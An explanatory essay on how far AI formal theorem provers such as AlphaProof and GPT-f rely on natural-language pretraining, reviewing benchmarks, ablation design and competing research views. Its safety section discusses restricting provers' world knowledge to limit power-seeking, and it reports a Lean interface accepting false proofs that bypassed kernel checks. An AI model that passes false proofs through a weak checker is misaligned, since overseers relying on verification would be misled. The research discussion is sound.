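# How much formal theorem proving depends on natural-language knowledge and informal reasoning

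## Formal proofs, provers and the four ways language enters

Formal theorem proving means writing mathematical proofs in a language so exact that a computer can check every step. The program that checks them is called a proof assistant, and the best known are Lean, Isabelle and Coq (now called Rocq). Mathematicians and engineers have used proof assistants to confirm the four-colour theorem and to verify a compiler for the C programming language, which took a great deal of expert labour. AI systems now do a growing share of this work. A prover is an AI system that searches for proofs, or writes them outright, until the proof assistant accepts one.

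Most current provers start from a language model, a neural network trained on an enormous body of human writing to predict the next piece of text. Many also reason at length in English before writing any formal code. The proof assistant checks only the formal code, and it accepts any valid proof, whatever its origin. Researchers disagree about how much proving skill would remain without ordinary language and everything it conveys about people and the physical world, partly because language enters a prover in more than one way.

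### One small theorem

Take the statement that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. An informal proof needs one line: assume P and Q; then Q holds, and P holds, and we are done. In Lean the same theorem and proof look like this:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro h
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line states the theorem. The lines below it are tactics, commands that change what remains to be proved. The tactic `intro h` moves the assumption into the list of known facts and labels it `h`, after which Lean displays this proof state:

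```
P Q : Prop
h : P ∧ Q
⊢ Q ∧ P
```

The known facts are listed above the open goal, which follows the `⊢` sign. `constructor` splits the goal into two smaller ones, Q and P. The two `exact` lines close them by taking the right half and then the left half of `h`, which completes the proof. *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, the official Lean textbook, compares tactics to the directions a mathematician gives a reader: unfold the definition, apply the previous lemma, simplify. Lean also accepts `sorry` in place of a missing proof, with a warning, so a user can write a proof sketch, an outline whose intermediate claims still lack proofs.

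The tactics build a single object, the proof term. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof and use the same theorem as an example. Their proof term is `fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩`, a function that takes a pair of proofs and returns them in the opposite order. Lean's kernel, the part of the program that everyone has to trust, checks that this term is a proof of the stated theorem. The labels don't affect this check, so the proof would still pass if `h` were renamed throughout.

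A harder example is problem B1 of the 1988 Putnam competition, a contest for North American undergraduates. It asks for a proof that for all integers a and b of at least 2 there are positive integers x, y and z with ab = xy + xz + yz + 1. *PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) prints a complete Lean proof by the language model GPT-4. The only inventive line is `use a - 1, b - 1, 1`, which gives the values of x, y and z. Standard tactics for arithmetic and algebra complete the proof. The finished proof doesn't show whether the model learned the trick from human solutions to similar problems or found it by trial and error.

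### How a prover finds a proof

Some provers write a whole proof before submitting it, while others apply one tactic at a time and read the new proof state after each. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) points out that a whole-proof system has to work out the proof state after every line itself, because Lean gives no feedback until the end. A step-by-step system can also work on each goal separately. For example, to show that n·m = 0 exactly when n = 0 or m = 0, one can split on whether each number is zero, which gives four goals. A search can then focus on whichever of the four is difficult.

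AlphaProof is a step-by-step prover, and most later sections depend on the stages of its training. Its developers first pretrained the network to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. They then fine-tuned it, continuing the training on a much narrower set of some 300,000 pairs, each containing a proof state and the tactic that a human chose there. These pairs came from Mathlib, the main library of human-written formal mathematics for Lean, which holds more than 255,000 proofs by Kripner and Straka's count.

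The longest stage was reinforcement learning, or learning from trial and error. AlphaProof attempted to prove or disprove millions of statements. Lean checked each attempt, so no human had to grade them, and the network trained on the successful ones. Each tactic carried a one-point penalty, which favoured short proofs. To produce the statements, the developers used autoformalization, the automatic translation of informal mathematics into a formal language. A language model turned roughly a million problems written in ordinary language into about 80 million formal ones. Wrong translations were still usable, since they yielded well-formed statements to prove or refute.

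To prove a new theorem, AlphaProof's network proposes tactics for the current proof state and estimates how many steps remain. A tree search tries the proposals in Lean, discards those that fail, and extends the branches that look shortest. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains further on machine-made variants of the problem.

### Keeping score

Two benchmarks recur in the literature. *MiniF2F* (2021) introduced 488 formalized problems, mostly from school mathematics and olympiads. It includes few geometry and combinatorics problems because those subjects are awkward to express in some proof assistants. PutnamBench covers the Putnam contest, so it also includes undergraduate analysis and algebra. It had 640 problems at its release in 2024 and now has 672.

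The usual score is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. When k is large, a prover can score well even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed. For example, a prover with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has about an 87% chance of solving it within 2,048 attempts. What counts as an attempt also varies. Tsoukalas and colleagues note that one attempt by a search-based system can be an entire search that calls the neural network many times.

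Both benchmarks have quirks that matter when testing the role of language. Roughly 60% of Putnam problems ask the contestant to find an answer as well as prove it, and finding it can be most of the work. Tsoukalas and colleagues therefore keep the answer separate from the theorem, so that a prover can either be given the answer or have to find it. They also checked that public repositories did not already contain formal proofs of their problems, but they acknowledge that a model may benefit from having trained on the informal solutions. A pretrained prover's good score could then partly reflect a memorized English solution.

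Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, found discrepancies between the formal and informal statements of more than half of the problems in miniF2F, and they published a corrected version. An experiment that gives a prover the English statement alongside the uncorrected formal one will sometimes mislead it, which could make language look less useful than it is.

The benchmarks are also close to saturated. GPT-4 solved one of PutnamBench's 640 Lean problems in 2024. As of August 2026, Logical Intelligence claims on its *Aleph prover* page to have solved all 672, at an average of about $74 per problem. Independent confirmation would matter little here, because a benchmark that two provers both solve completely can't show which of them needed language. The Lean project has since opened lean-eval, a collection meant for harder problems.

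### Four routes for language

The most obvious route is knowledge in the weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Pretraining on human text can teach a model mathematical tricks, programming habits, the names of lemmas, and a good deal that has nothing to do with mathematics. Researchers can test this route by training the same kind of network without the text, or with different text, and comparing the results.

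Provers can also use language while working on a proof. A chain of thought is the working a model writes before its final answer, and provers such as Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 mix explanations in ordinary language with their formal code. One way to test whether the explanations help is to prevent the prover from writing them. But each written token also gives the model another round of computation, so this test removes computation as well as language.

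Language also enters through the input, which can include informal proofs supplied as a guide, comments, descriptions of definitions, and names. Anyone who knows the naming conventions can tell from the name `Nat.le_trans` that the lemma concerns natural numbers, "less than or equal", and transitivity. An experimenter can delete the informal proofs and descriptions, or replace the names with meaningless ones, without changing the logic.

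Language also enters through training data translated from human-written problems, and this route is the easiest to overlook. A prover that never sees English may still depend on people's choice of problems for its skill, because olympiad problems are carefully selected as worth proving. The relevant comparison is with training on problems invented by a machine.

AlphaProof shows that a prover can depend on language in some of these ways and not others. It writes no English while proving; its network outputs only tactics and a difficulty estimate. But the network was pretrained on 300 billion tokens, and its practice material was based on a million human problems. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested hundreds of candidate answers for the problems that asked for one. AlphaProof quickly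 refuted most of the wrong candidates and proved three of the five problems it attempted. Some of the informal reasoning therefore took place before AlphaProof received the final theorem.

Kripner and Straka's NanoProof shows that a prover trained "from scratch" can still learn from human text. They started from random initial weights, without an existing language model, but the base training used 10 billion tokens of mathematical and code-related writing, and the practice problems were 96,967 autoformalized statements. During training they also renamed hypotheses at random and shuffled their order. This weakens one source of meaning in the input, but they left the names of Mathlib's lemmas unchanged.

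Testing one route reveals little about the others. It may not even show how important that route is, because the same information can reach the model by more than one route. If a model's weights already encode the standard trick for a problem, removing the informal proof from its input may barely affect performance, while the same change could severely hurt a model with weaker pretraining. The performance losses measured in separate experiments therefore cannot simply be added together.

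### Measuring what is lost

An ablation removes one ingredient and measures how much performance drops. If the intact prover solves a share s(C) of problems with an amount of compute C, and the stripped-down prover solves a share s₀(C), the loss at equal compute is s(C) − s₀(C), in percentage points. Another measure is the ratio C₀/C, where C₀ is the compute the stripped-down prover needs to match the intact one, so that s₀(C₀) = s(C). If the stripped-down prover levels off below s(C), no such C₀ exists, and more compute cannot make up for the missing ingredient.

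The two measures can make the same loss look very different in size. With two minutes of search per problem on one of Google's TPU chips, AlphaProof solved 27.9% of a held-out part of PutnamBench; with twelve TPU hours it solved 39.4%. If removing some ingredient lowered the twelve-hour score to 27.9%, the loss could be described as 11.5 points or as a 360-fold increase in the search needed to reach 27.9%. On miniF2F, where AlphaProof solves nearly every problem, the same 360-fold increase in search raised the score only from 96.3% to 97.7%, so losing a point or two on a nearly solved benchmark may mean a very large loss of efficiency.

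A comparison at "equal compute" also has to specify which compute to count. By Kripner and Straka's count, AlphaProof's autoformalization took 100,000 TPU-days, more than the 80,000 used for its main reinforcement learning. They estimate that training the pretrained base model behind another system, BFS-Prover, took about a thousand times as much compute as the whole of NanoProof. A comparison that counts only the final search leaves out the pretraining that such a prover benefits from. Counting all the compute is also difficult, because one base model can serve many purposes and its training can't be attributed to theorem proving alone.

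Comparing a published prover that relies heavily on language with one that relies on it little cannot replace the experiment, because results also depend on budget. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reproduces the PutnamBench rankings of January 2026, which give budgets in dollars for some systems, days on a graphics processor for others, and pass@k for the rest. Aleph Prover alone appears three times, with 500 problems solved under a $100 limit, 637 under $400 and 668 under $1,400. The difference of 168 problems between the lowest and highest budgets has nothing to do with language, yet it is far larger than many gaps between rival systems.

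Provers' scores are hard to compare even when they are reported in the same unit. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports 93.03% on miniF2F at pass@2048, against 92.2% at pass@8192 for the earlier Goedel-Prover-V2. This is good evidence that the newer prover needs fewer attempts, but it doesn't show why, because the two systems were also trained differently. Hubert and colleagues add that they used a corrected miniF2F while other groups used other versions, and Kripner and Straka list differences in Lean versions and search budgets. A real ablation holds all of these factors fixed. Such experiments take a lot of resources, and Kripner and Straka say they had enough for only one, on a detail of their search method.

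### Why the answer matters for AI safety

Some safety proposals depend on proofs from AI systems that nobody fully trusts. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want AI systems to have a quantitative guarantee, ideally a formal proof, that their behaviour meets a safety specification relative to a mathematical model of the world. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this approach among its research priorities. Finding such proofs is hard and checking them is comparatively easy, so *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes that a powerful AI find the proofs while people trust only a verifier of a few hundred lines. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an agent which interacts only with a theorem prover, and trains only on mathematics and computer science, would have no significant knowledge of the outside world and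 so less scope for seeking power. If provers turn out to need broad human text, restricting their training in this way would make them less capable. Even if they don't need it, their training data would still include natural-language mathematics and computer science, and the latter covers networks and security. Restricting what a prover knows about the world also does not prevent a faulty checker from accepting false proofs. An older Lean interface, which bypassed the kernel's checks, accepted 12 false proofs from NanoProof, a small model trained on a narrow range of data.

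## Three views of what language contributes

Researchers in theorem proving disagree about how much of the mathematics is finished before anyone writes formal code. On the informal-first view, people and models find a proof by reasoning loosely in words, and the formal version records what they found. On the head-start view, human text helps a prover at first, but practice with a proof assistant can eventually replace what the text supplied. On the symbolic view, a proof is a pattern of symbols, so search guided by other formal proofs is enough wherever someone has encoded the subject well.

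The inequality 10a ≤ 28a² + 1, which holds for every real number a, shows the difference. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) gives an informal proof, which rewrites the claim as 0 ≤ 28a² − 10a + 1 and completes the square. Since (a − 5/28)² is never negative, multiplying it by 28 gives 28a² − 10a + 25/28 ≥ 0, and the claim follows because 25/28 is less than 1.

On the informal-first view, the idea of completing the square is the mathematics, and the rest is routine detail. On the head-start view, a prover could learn to try that square because similar steps had worked before, without learning the trick's name. On the symbolic view, the trick is optional because Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides every statement of this kind about the real numbers, although such algorithms become impractically slow as the number of variables grows.

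### The informal-first view

Christian Szegedy, then at Google Research, made an early and detailed case for this view in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He argues that a machine could learn general reasoning by learning to read mathematics and turn it into formal language. In a draft from July 2019, he concedes that a system for formal reasoning would be simpler without natural language, but describes three problems that a system without it would face.

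The first is a shortage of material. A prover needs a wide range of formal statements for training, and more for testing, but people have formalized only a tiny part of mathematics. The second is communication, because a system that developed its own definitions would produce "alien mathematics that is very hard to decipher". The third is that people would have to formalize each new field by hand before the system could work in it.

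Only the shortage of material directly affects proving skill. Alien mathematics would inconvenience human readers, but the system producing it might still be an excellent prover. Formalizing by hand takes human work, though less than it used to. Slides from the Topos Institute (2026) describe "amazing progress" in autoformalization during 2025, but also note that people still checked and corrected the translations.

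One way around the shortage is to let the machine invent its own problems, as game-playing programs do when they play against themselves. Szegedy objects that mathematics contains infinitely many true statements, and nearly all of them are worthless as practice. A program could prove correct additions of ever larger numbers forever and learn almost nothing. It needs some measure of which statements are interesting, and Szegedy thinks nobody has one. Results that mattered a century ago can look trivial today, and no one can tell in advance which fields will be useful. In his conference slides, *A Promising Path To Autoformalization and General AI* (2020), he writes that "Math cannot be done via self-play unless the interestingness problem is solved." The safest substitute for such a measure is the mathematics that people have already thought worth writing down, and most of it exists only in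 natural language.

He also expects reasoning and translation to improve each other. A better reasoner can fill larger gaps in an informal argument, and a better translator gives the reasoner more formal material to learn from, so he thinks a system that does both would be easier to build than one that does either alone.

In his proposed design, one network assigns each formal statement s a vector e(s), a list of numbers chosen so that statements with similar meanings lie close together. A second network takes an image of a page p from a paper and predicts a vector a(p), its estimate of the vector for the correct formalization. A third guides a search towards that target. Each step of the search derives a new theorem by formal inference from theorems already proved, and the network earns a reward when a new theorem s has a vector e(s) close to a(p). If the theorem is close enough and isn't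 trivial, the system treats it as a translation of the page and trains on the pair.

Szegedy chose this roundabout method because he expected direct translation to fail. Mathematical papers leave assumptions unstated, rely on textbooks for definitions, and use the same term in slightly different senses. He was too pessimistic about direct translation, which the field has since adopted, as AlphaProof's developers did. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), which Szegedy co-wrote, used it towards the same goal of connecting automated provers to mathematics written only in natural language. His larger claim, that provers would need human mathematics as a source of problems, doesn't depend on the translation method.

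Jiang and colleagues blame the slow progress of deep learning in formal theorem proving mainly on scarce formal data. The largest collection of formal proofs they knew of, written in Isabelle, was less than 0.6 gigabytes, far smaller than the datasets researchers normally use in vision or language processing. They accept that synthetic data and reinforcement learning ease the shortage, but say these methods leave most human-written proofs unused. They instead turn an informal proof into a formal sketch with the same main steps and let an automated prover fill the gaps.

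Jiang and colleagues require only that the informal proof be useful for producing a good sketch. It can contain mistakes, because the proof assistant will reject any that survive. This makes the informal-first view much easier to defend, since its supporters only have to claim that reasoning in words is a good way to decide what to prove next, not that it is reliable.

*Epistemic Value of Proof* describes a related tradition in the philosophy of mathematics, which criticizes the idea that an informal proof is just an abbreviated formal one. Some of these critics hold that informal proofs contain knowledge of the subject that formal proofs lack. In the inequality above, a reader can learn from "complete the square" what to try on the next quadratic, but may not learn this from a list of checked steps. The argument is convincing for a single formal proof but weaker for a large collection of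 them. A network trained on thousands of formal proofs might learn when to complete the square without any verbal instruction, so provers may need knowledge that goes beyond any one proof but not need it in words.

### The head-start view

David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and pioneer of the field, give the general form of this view in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that imitating people can make a system competent at many things but probably can't make it superhuman in fields such as mathematics. Useful human data is running out, and by definition it doesn't contain new theorems. Experience, by contrast, keeps supplying new data as the learner improves. A stronger prover can solve harder problems, and its solutions become harder material for the next round of training.

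Silver and Sutton also distrust human judgement as a source of feedback, because a system graded by people can't discover strategies that the graders undervalue. A proof assistant accepts any proof whose steps are all valid, however ugly or bizarre. They point to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that discovered new strategies in chess and Go through self-play. Their position extends an argument Sutton made in 2019. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* summarizes that argument as the claim that AI's biggest leaps have come from learning with massive computation and little built-in knowledge.

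They accept that a language model can reason by writing out a chain of thought and reading it back, which in principle lets it run any algorithm. But the text then serves as working memory, and they think human language is very unlikely to be the best medium for that. A system could instead learn to use its own symbols, or continuous quantities that don't correspond to words.

Human reasoning can also bring in human mistakes. An AI trained on the thinking of a thousand years ago, they suggest, might have explained physics in religious terms, and one trained on the thinking of three hundred years ago in Newtonian terms. People replaced these explanations by testing their ideas against the world. The parallel with mathematics is only partial, because a proof assistant will expose a false proof but doesn't check whether a definition is useful or a problem is interesting. A prover could therefore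 inherit poor mathematical taste and practise for years without correcting it.

Silver also worked on AlphaProof, and Hubert and colleagues make the same case for mathematics in their paper on it. They conclude that "learning at scale from grounded experience" produces complex mathematical reasoning, where "grounded" means that the feedback comes from Lean. They contrast this with language models that reason informally, whose work is hard to verify when no reference solution exists. The position paper *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) also calls formal systems indispensable for further progress because they check reasoning and return feedback automatically, but it presents them as a complement to informal methods.

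Hubert and colleagues concede that pretraining on code and mathematical text is "an essential foundation" for learning from the much smaller formal datasets. They also concede that theorem proving has no equivalent of the opening position in chess, from which a program can reach every other position by playing. Someone has to supply the statements to prove, and theirs came from human problems. They largely agree with Szegedy on this point. Their supporters sometimes pass over both concessions. Silver and Sutton say that AlphaProof began with about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs and then generated a hundred million more, but they mention neither the pretraining text nor the human problems behind the practice statements.

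So AlphaProof does not show that experience can replace language. The head-start view is better read as a forecast that the human contribution should matter less and less, because it is roughly fixed while experience keeps accumulating. Silver and Sutton also remark that experience and human data aren't exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience and humans are part of that experience. By the same reasoning, human-chosen problems could count as part of a prover's environment. That would answer one objection to the view, but it would also make the claim considerably weaker.

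Szegedy's own position may have moved in this direction. According to the page for his TWIML AI interview, *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy*, he now sees autoformalization as a source of verified training data for models that surpass human scientists in specialized fields. His approach still starts from human text, but the finished system is supposed to go well beyond it. Silver and Sutton share one of his older worries, that systems which abandon human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret.

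### The symbolic view

The symbolic view is much older than machine learning. *Human mathematics and reasoning machines* traces it to the crisis over the foundations of mathematics. Non-Euclidean geometry, badly behaved functions and the paradoxes of infinite sets had shown mathematicians that their intuition could mislead them. In 1899 David Hilbert published an axiomatic treatment of Euclidean geometry. According to a remark attributed to him, one should be able to replace its points, lines and planes with tables, chairs and beer glasses. Only the stated relations between the objects matter to a proof. If so, knowing what a line looks like doesn't help anyone check the proof, and it may tempt people to assume things they haven't proved.

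Automated-reasoning researchers built programs on this principle. A typical one, the prover E, adds the negation of the desired theorem to the known facts and derives consequences until it reaches a contradiction. At each step it picks one unprocessed formula and combines it with the formulas it has already processed. The number of unprocessed formulas soon becomes enormous, so success depends on which ones the program picks. A neural network can learn to pick well from the prover's past searches, as Szegedy's slides describe. After a successful search, the formulas that contributed to the proof become good examples and the rest become bad ones, so training the network, like the search itself, requires no English.

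In slides hosted by the Topos Institute (2022), Josef Urban, a leading figure in this tradition, lists analogy and pattern-matching alongside deduction as parts of mathematical thinking. He argues that libraries of formal proofs are a large body of material suited to a machine that has to learn these skills, and concludes, "So let's develop strong AI on them!" *Some Combinations of Machine Learning and Theorem Proving* (Urban, 2024) describes a loop of proving and learning over 57,880 problems from the library of Mizar, one of the oldest proof assistants. The prover attempts the problems, its successes train the component that guides the search, and the improved prover tries again.

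People chose and wrote everything in that library, so the loop uses no prose but still relies on human mathematics. In a result from Szegedy's slides, a prover that learned by trial and error, without human proofs, did better than one trained to imitate them, but the theorems it attempted also came from a human-written library.

Some symbolic proofs are far beyond what a person could plan in words. Szegedy's draft cites the 200-terabyte proof that solved the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, a question about colouring the whole numbers. The programs that produced it, called SAT solvers, determine whether a formula built from true-or-false variables can be true. But he also points out that they can't even prove that a + b = b + a for all whole numbers, because that claim covers infinitely many cases. People had to find an encoding that reduced the colouring problem to a finite question.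 The symbolic view is strongest once such an encoding exists, and it offers much less guidance on how to find one.

Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, make the modern case with AlphaGeometry. Like Jiang and colleagues, they start from the shortage of formal proofs, but they draw the opposite conclusion. Translating human proofs into formal language is laborious, and harder in geometry than in most subjects, so they generated millions of theorems and proofs by machine instead. A network trained from scratch on this synthetic material guides a symbolic engine, a hand-written program that derives consequences by fixed rules. Trinh and colleagues call the network a language model because of its architecture, not because it learned English.

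AlphaGeometry therefore challenges the informal-first view where it seems strongest. As in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, a learned model makes the suggestions and a conventional program does the routine work, but AlphaGeometry's model learned to do this without reading human proofs. The obvious reply is that plane geometry is unusually convenient, because people had already found a compact language for it and written an engine that reasons well in that language. Szegedy's complaint about formalizing each new field by hand applies fully to any attempt to repeat the approach elsewhere.

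The three views don't correspond to three separate groups of researchers. Yuhuai Wu was a senior author of *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* and an author of the AlphaGeometry paper. Urban did early work on autoformalization, and Szegedy thanks him for it. A person can reasonably hold the symbolic view about plane geometry and the informal-first view about, say, algebraic topology.

### What would count against each view

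Few of these authors say what result would change their minds, but their arguments imply some answers. For each question, the table gives the result that would be hardest to reconcile with each view.

| Question | Against informal-first | Against head-start | Against symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the benefit of pretraining vanish with enough formal data? | It vanishes, even on problems that need a new idea | It levels off above zero, however long the prover practises | It stays large even in a well-encoded field |
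| Does the benefit of words grow with difficulty? | It doesn't grow, or non-verbal computation helps just as much | It grows, and learned non-verbal reasoning never catches up | It grows even in a well-encoded field, and equal spending on search can't match it |
| Do provers fail when names lose their meaning? | They do about as well as before | They fail, and further practice doesn't repair the loss | They fail even if they trained on meaningless names from the start |
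| Can useful problems be invented without human text? | Yes, in many different fields | No, and practice stalls without human problems | No, not even in a well-encoded field |

Suppose two provers train on the same amount of formal data, but only one was pretrained on human text. The head-start view implies that the gap between their scores approaches zero as the formal data grows, while the informal-first view implies that a gap remains, at least on problems that need a new idea. The test problems have to stay hard, because the gap would close under either view if both provers could solve nearly all of them. If the formal data consists of translated human problems, a vanishing gap would show only that a prover can do without pretraining on prose.

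Researchers can compare several prover designs to separate the effect of words from that of the extra computation that comes with them. *Search, Reason or Recombine?* (2025), a conference talk, describes a range of provers between pure search and long chains of thought, with and without informal reasoning. Researchers also need to define difficulty carefully. Verifying a computer chip can take a huge number of logical steps, most of them straightforward, while a short olympiad proof may depend on one surprising construction. The informal-first view implies that words should help much more with the olympiad proof. If words helped equally with both, the model would more likely be benefiting from extra working memory.

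A prover trained on ordinary names may rely on them only because they were available. If it fails after an experimenter scrambles them, then this prover used the names, but another might learn to manage without them. Retraining with meaningless names is the stronger test. Even if the retrained prover performed just as well, that would not refute the informal-first view as a whole, since a model can plan in English while using arbitrary labels in its code.

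Training on machine-invented problems is the hardest approach to judge fairly, because people choose the theorems in any test, which favours a prover trained on human mathematics. A prover trained on invented problems might be very good at subjects that no benchmark covers. Szegedy's slides also raise the question of how to evaluate mathematics that is alien to us. Success on human benchmarks would therefore be strong evidence that invented problems are enough, but failure would be harder to interpret.

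## What pretraining on ordinary text adds to a prover

The head-start and informal-first views disagree about how long pretraining on human text helps. Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, measured that help at OpenAI by training a prover, GPT-f, on the same formal proofs with and without pretraining. The experiment is old. Its largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, and it predates the miniF2F and PutnamBench benchmarks. It is still worth studying in detail because the runs differ in almost nothing but their pretraining.

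### The GPT-f experiment

GPT-f writes proofs in Metamath, a formal language in which each proof step takes a theorem from the library and substitutes for its variables so that its conclusion matches the current goal. To prove 3 + 2 = 5, for example, GPT-f can apply the theorem that two things equal to a third are equal to each other, but it then has to supply the third thing. If it picks 4 + 1, it still has to prove 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5, and the second follows from the definition of 5. A program can hardly find 4 + 1 by mechanical matching, which is why Polu and Sutskever turned to a model that generates text.

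GPT-f was trained on about 3 million proof steps from Metamath's main library of some 38,000 theorems, plus a small amount of machine-generated arithmetic and algebra, for a total of roughly a billion tokens. To prove a new theorem, the model proposes 32 steps for an open goal, a verifier rejects the invalid ones, and the search continues from the goals the model rates as most promising. Each search expands up to 128 goals, and each theorem gets four searches. The score is the share of about 1,000 held-out theorems that GPT-f proves.

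Polu and Sutskever trained some models directly on the formal proofs, starting from random weights. They first pretrained others on 260 billion tokens of CommonCrawl, a general crawl of the web. They then pretrained some of the CommonCrawl models on another 16 billion tokens, either of code from GitHub or of WebMath, a mixture of equal parts GitHub code, mathematics preprints, and questions and answers from Math StackExchange.

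| Training before the formal proofs | 160 million parameters | 700 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.96% | 31.58% |
| CommonCrawl | 32.34% | 39.61% |
| CommonCrawl, then GitHub | 33.61% | 41.55% |
| CommonCrawl, then WebMath | 34.79% | 42.56% |

Pretraining on CommonCrawl and WebMath added 10.98 points for the larger model, and CommonCrawl alone added 8.03 of those (about 73%). For the smaller model, CommonCrawl added 3.38 of 5.83 points (58%). Most of the gain therefore came from text that was not selected for its mathematics.

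Pretraining also increased the benefit of a larger model. Without it, more than quadrupling the number of parameters raised the score by 2.62 points, less than the web text alone did for the small model. With the full pretraining, the same increase in size raised it by 7.77 points. The models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict unseen text (1 is perfect), shows the same pattern. On held-out proof steps, the two from-scratch models scored 1.041 and 1.040, so the larger one had barely learned anything extra. After WebMath, the scores were 1.029 and 1.024. A billion tokens of formal proofs were apparently too few to make use of the larger network, and text made up some of the shortage. Even with pretraining, though, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 42.39%, no better than the 700-million one. Polu and Sutskever suspect that the limited training set had again become the bottleneck,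 but they say an uneven spread of difficulty among the test theorems could also explain the result.

The gain is surprising given how little English a Metamath proof contains. Goals consist of symbols and abbreviations, such as `Homeo` for homeomorphisms. GPT-f also writes out the statement of each theorem it applies instead of citing it by name, so descriptive lemma names could not have helped it much. Pretraining on web text therefore helped mostly through what the model had stored in its weights, rather than by helping it read English in the proofs.

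### How to read the 73 percent

The design of the experiment doesn't support reading the 73% as the share that general knowledge of the world contributes, mainly because CommonCrawl came first and was about 16 times larger than the data that followed. The GitHub and WebMath runs both began from a CommonCrawl model, so code and mathematics could add only what the model had not already learned from the web text. Polu and Sutskever did not report a model that trained on code alone or mathematics alone before the formal proofs. If a WebMath-only model had reached 41%, for example, one could credit mathematical text with nearly the whole gain and general web text with very little.

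CommonCrawl also contains a good deal of mathematics, so "general web text" describes it only loosely. *Llemma* (Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) used training data from OpenWebMath, which consists of 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages from CommonCrawl. The Metamath community also publishes its library online, with a page for each theorem, and a crawl could have picked up some of those pages. GPT-f's pretraining data might therefore have included a few of the test theorems. The comparison between CommonCrawl pretraining and random weights comes closest to isolating the effect of ordinary text, but it doesn't separate the effect of knowledge about people and places from that of mathematics and code.

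The comparison between GitHub and WebMath is narrower and in some ways more informative. Both runs started from the same model and used the same number of extra tokens, but WebMath replaced two-thirds of the code with mathematical writing. This raised the score by 1.18 points for the smaller model and 1.01 for the larger. Polu and Sutskever accept that most of what transfers from pretraining could be shallow and syntactic, but they take this gain as a sign that some of it is more elaborate. On a test of about 1,000 theorems, the gain amounts to 10 to 12 proofs. It appeared at both model sizes, but it is weak evidence for anything resembling mathematical understanding.

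The experiment also can't show whether the benefit of text fades as formal data accumulates, as it should under the head-start view, because the formal training set was small and its size stayed essentially fixed. The models trained from scratch went over it about 18 times, so more passes probably wouldn't have closed the gap, but new proofs might have. Polu and Sutskever suggested training on different fractions of the dataset as future work.

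GPT-f also learned from its own proof searches. It searched for proofs of its training theorems, and was then retrained on the proofs it found and on a record of which goals it had resolved. After two rounds, the 160-million-parameter model's success rate rose from 34.79% to 40.70%. This gain of 5.91 points is almost exactly what it had gained from pretraining on CommonCrawl and WebMath together, so learning from its own proofs can help a model as much as pretraining, at least if the model is small. But every model retrained this way had already been pretrained on WebMath, and the experiment would have been far more useful with one that had not. A model trained from scratch might have caught up, or it might have fallen further behind because it found fewer proofs to learn from.

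The choice of test theorems also limits the conclusion. Polu and Sutskever drew them at random from the same library as the training set, where a theorem often closely resembles others. The informal-first view is mainly about problems that need a new idea, and GPT-f's score provides little evidence about those.

### Symbol puzzles in place of text

The pretrained GPT-f models had processed at least 260 billion more tokens than the ones trained from scratch, so perhaps any large body of structured data would have helped, even if it wasn't in a human language. Wu, Rabe and colleagues (2021) tested a version of this idea in *LIME* by pretraining models on puzzles that contain no words or mathematical facts.

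Each puzzle has three parts. The rule is a random string of symbols, such as A*A+B=C. The case gives a replacement for each capital letter, for example a for A, b for B and d+e for C. The result is the string after substitution, a*a+b=d+e. The model is given two of the parts and has to produce the third. Wu and colleagues named the three versions deduction, abduction and induction, after the logician Charles Peirce's classification of reasoning, though they don't claim that solving the puzzles teaches a model exactly those abilities. They chose new symbols for every puzzle so that a model could not memorize what any symbol meant. Pretraining took about two hours on one graphics processor.

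They then trained the models on IsarStep, a task built from Isabelle proofs. A model sees part of a proof with one intermediate claim removed and has to restore that claim. Without pretraining, a model restored 20.4% of the claims on its first guess. Pretraining on a mixture of the three puzzles raised this to 26.9%. Pretraining on Metamath proof steps gave 23.1%, and pretraining on English-to-German translation gave 17.2%, which is worse than no pretraining. The Metamath and translation runs each used 40 times as much computation as pretraining on the puzzles.

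Taken at face value, this counts against the idea that provers need language, and one of LIME's authors was Szegedy, whose case for the informal-first view opened the debate. However, the translation result deserves less weight than the puzzle result. Before moving a model to IsarStep, Wu and colleagues had to discard its output layer and its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word or symbol, because the vocabularies didn't match. The translation model therefore lost much of what it had learned about individual words, and its remaining layers had to process unfamiliar symbols. When Wu and colleagues gave the puzzles the same vocabulary as IsarStep and kept all the weights, the score hardly changed (26.7%), as one would expect, because they had designed the puzzles to make symbols meaningless. That result doesn't show that word embeddings are worthless to a model that has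 learned from text.

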